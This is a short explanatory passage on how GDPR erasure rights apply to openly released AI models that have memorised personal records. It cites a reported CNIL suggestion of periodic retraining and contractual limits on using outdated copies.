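
Publishing a model's weights also makes privacy harder to protect, because an erasure request may arrive after thousands of people have downloaded the model. If a company has made personal data public and must erase it, Article 17 requires the company to take reasonable steps to tell other organisations processing the data about the request. Whether releasing a model that has memorised a record counts as making the data public is a separate legal question.

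According to PPC Land, CNIL suggests that developers retrain periodically to handle many requests at once, give users the updated model, and require them by contract to use only regularly updated versions. This could work for a bank that wants to comply with the law, but the woman's record would remain in any old copy someone chose to keep.
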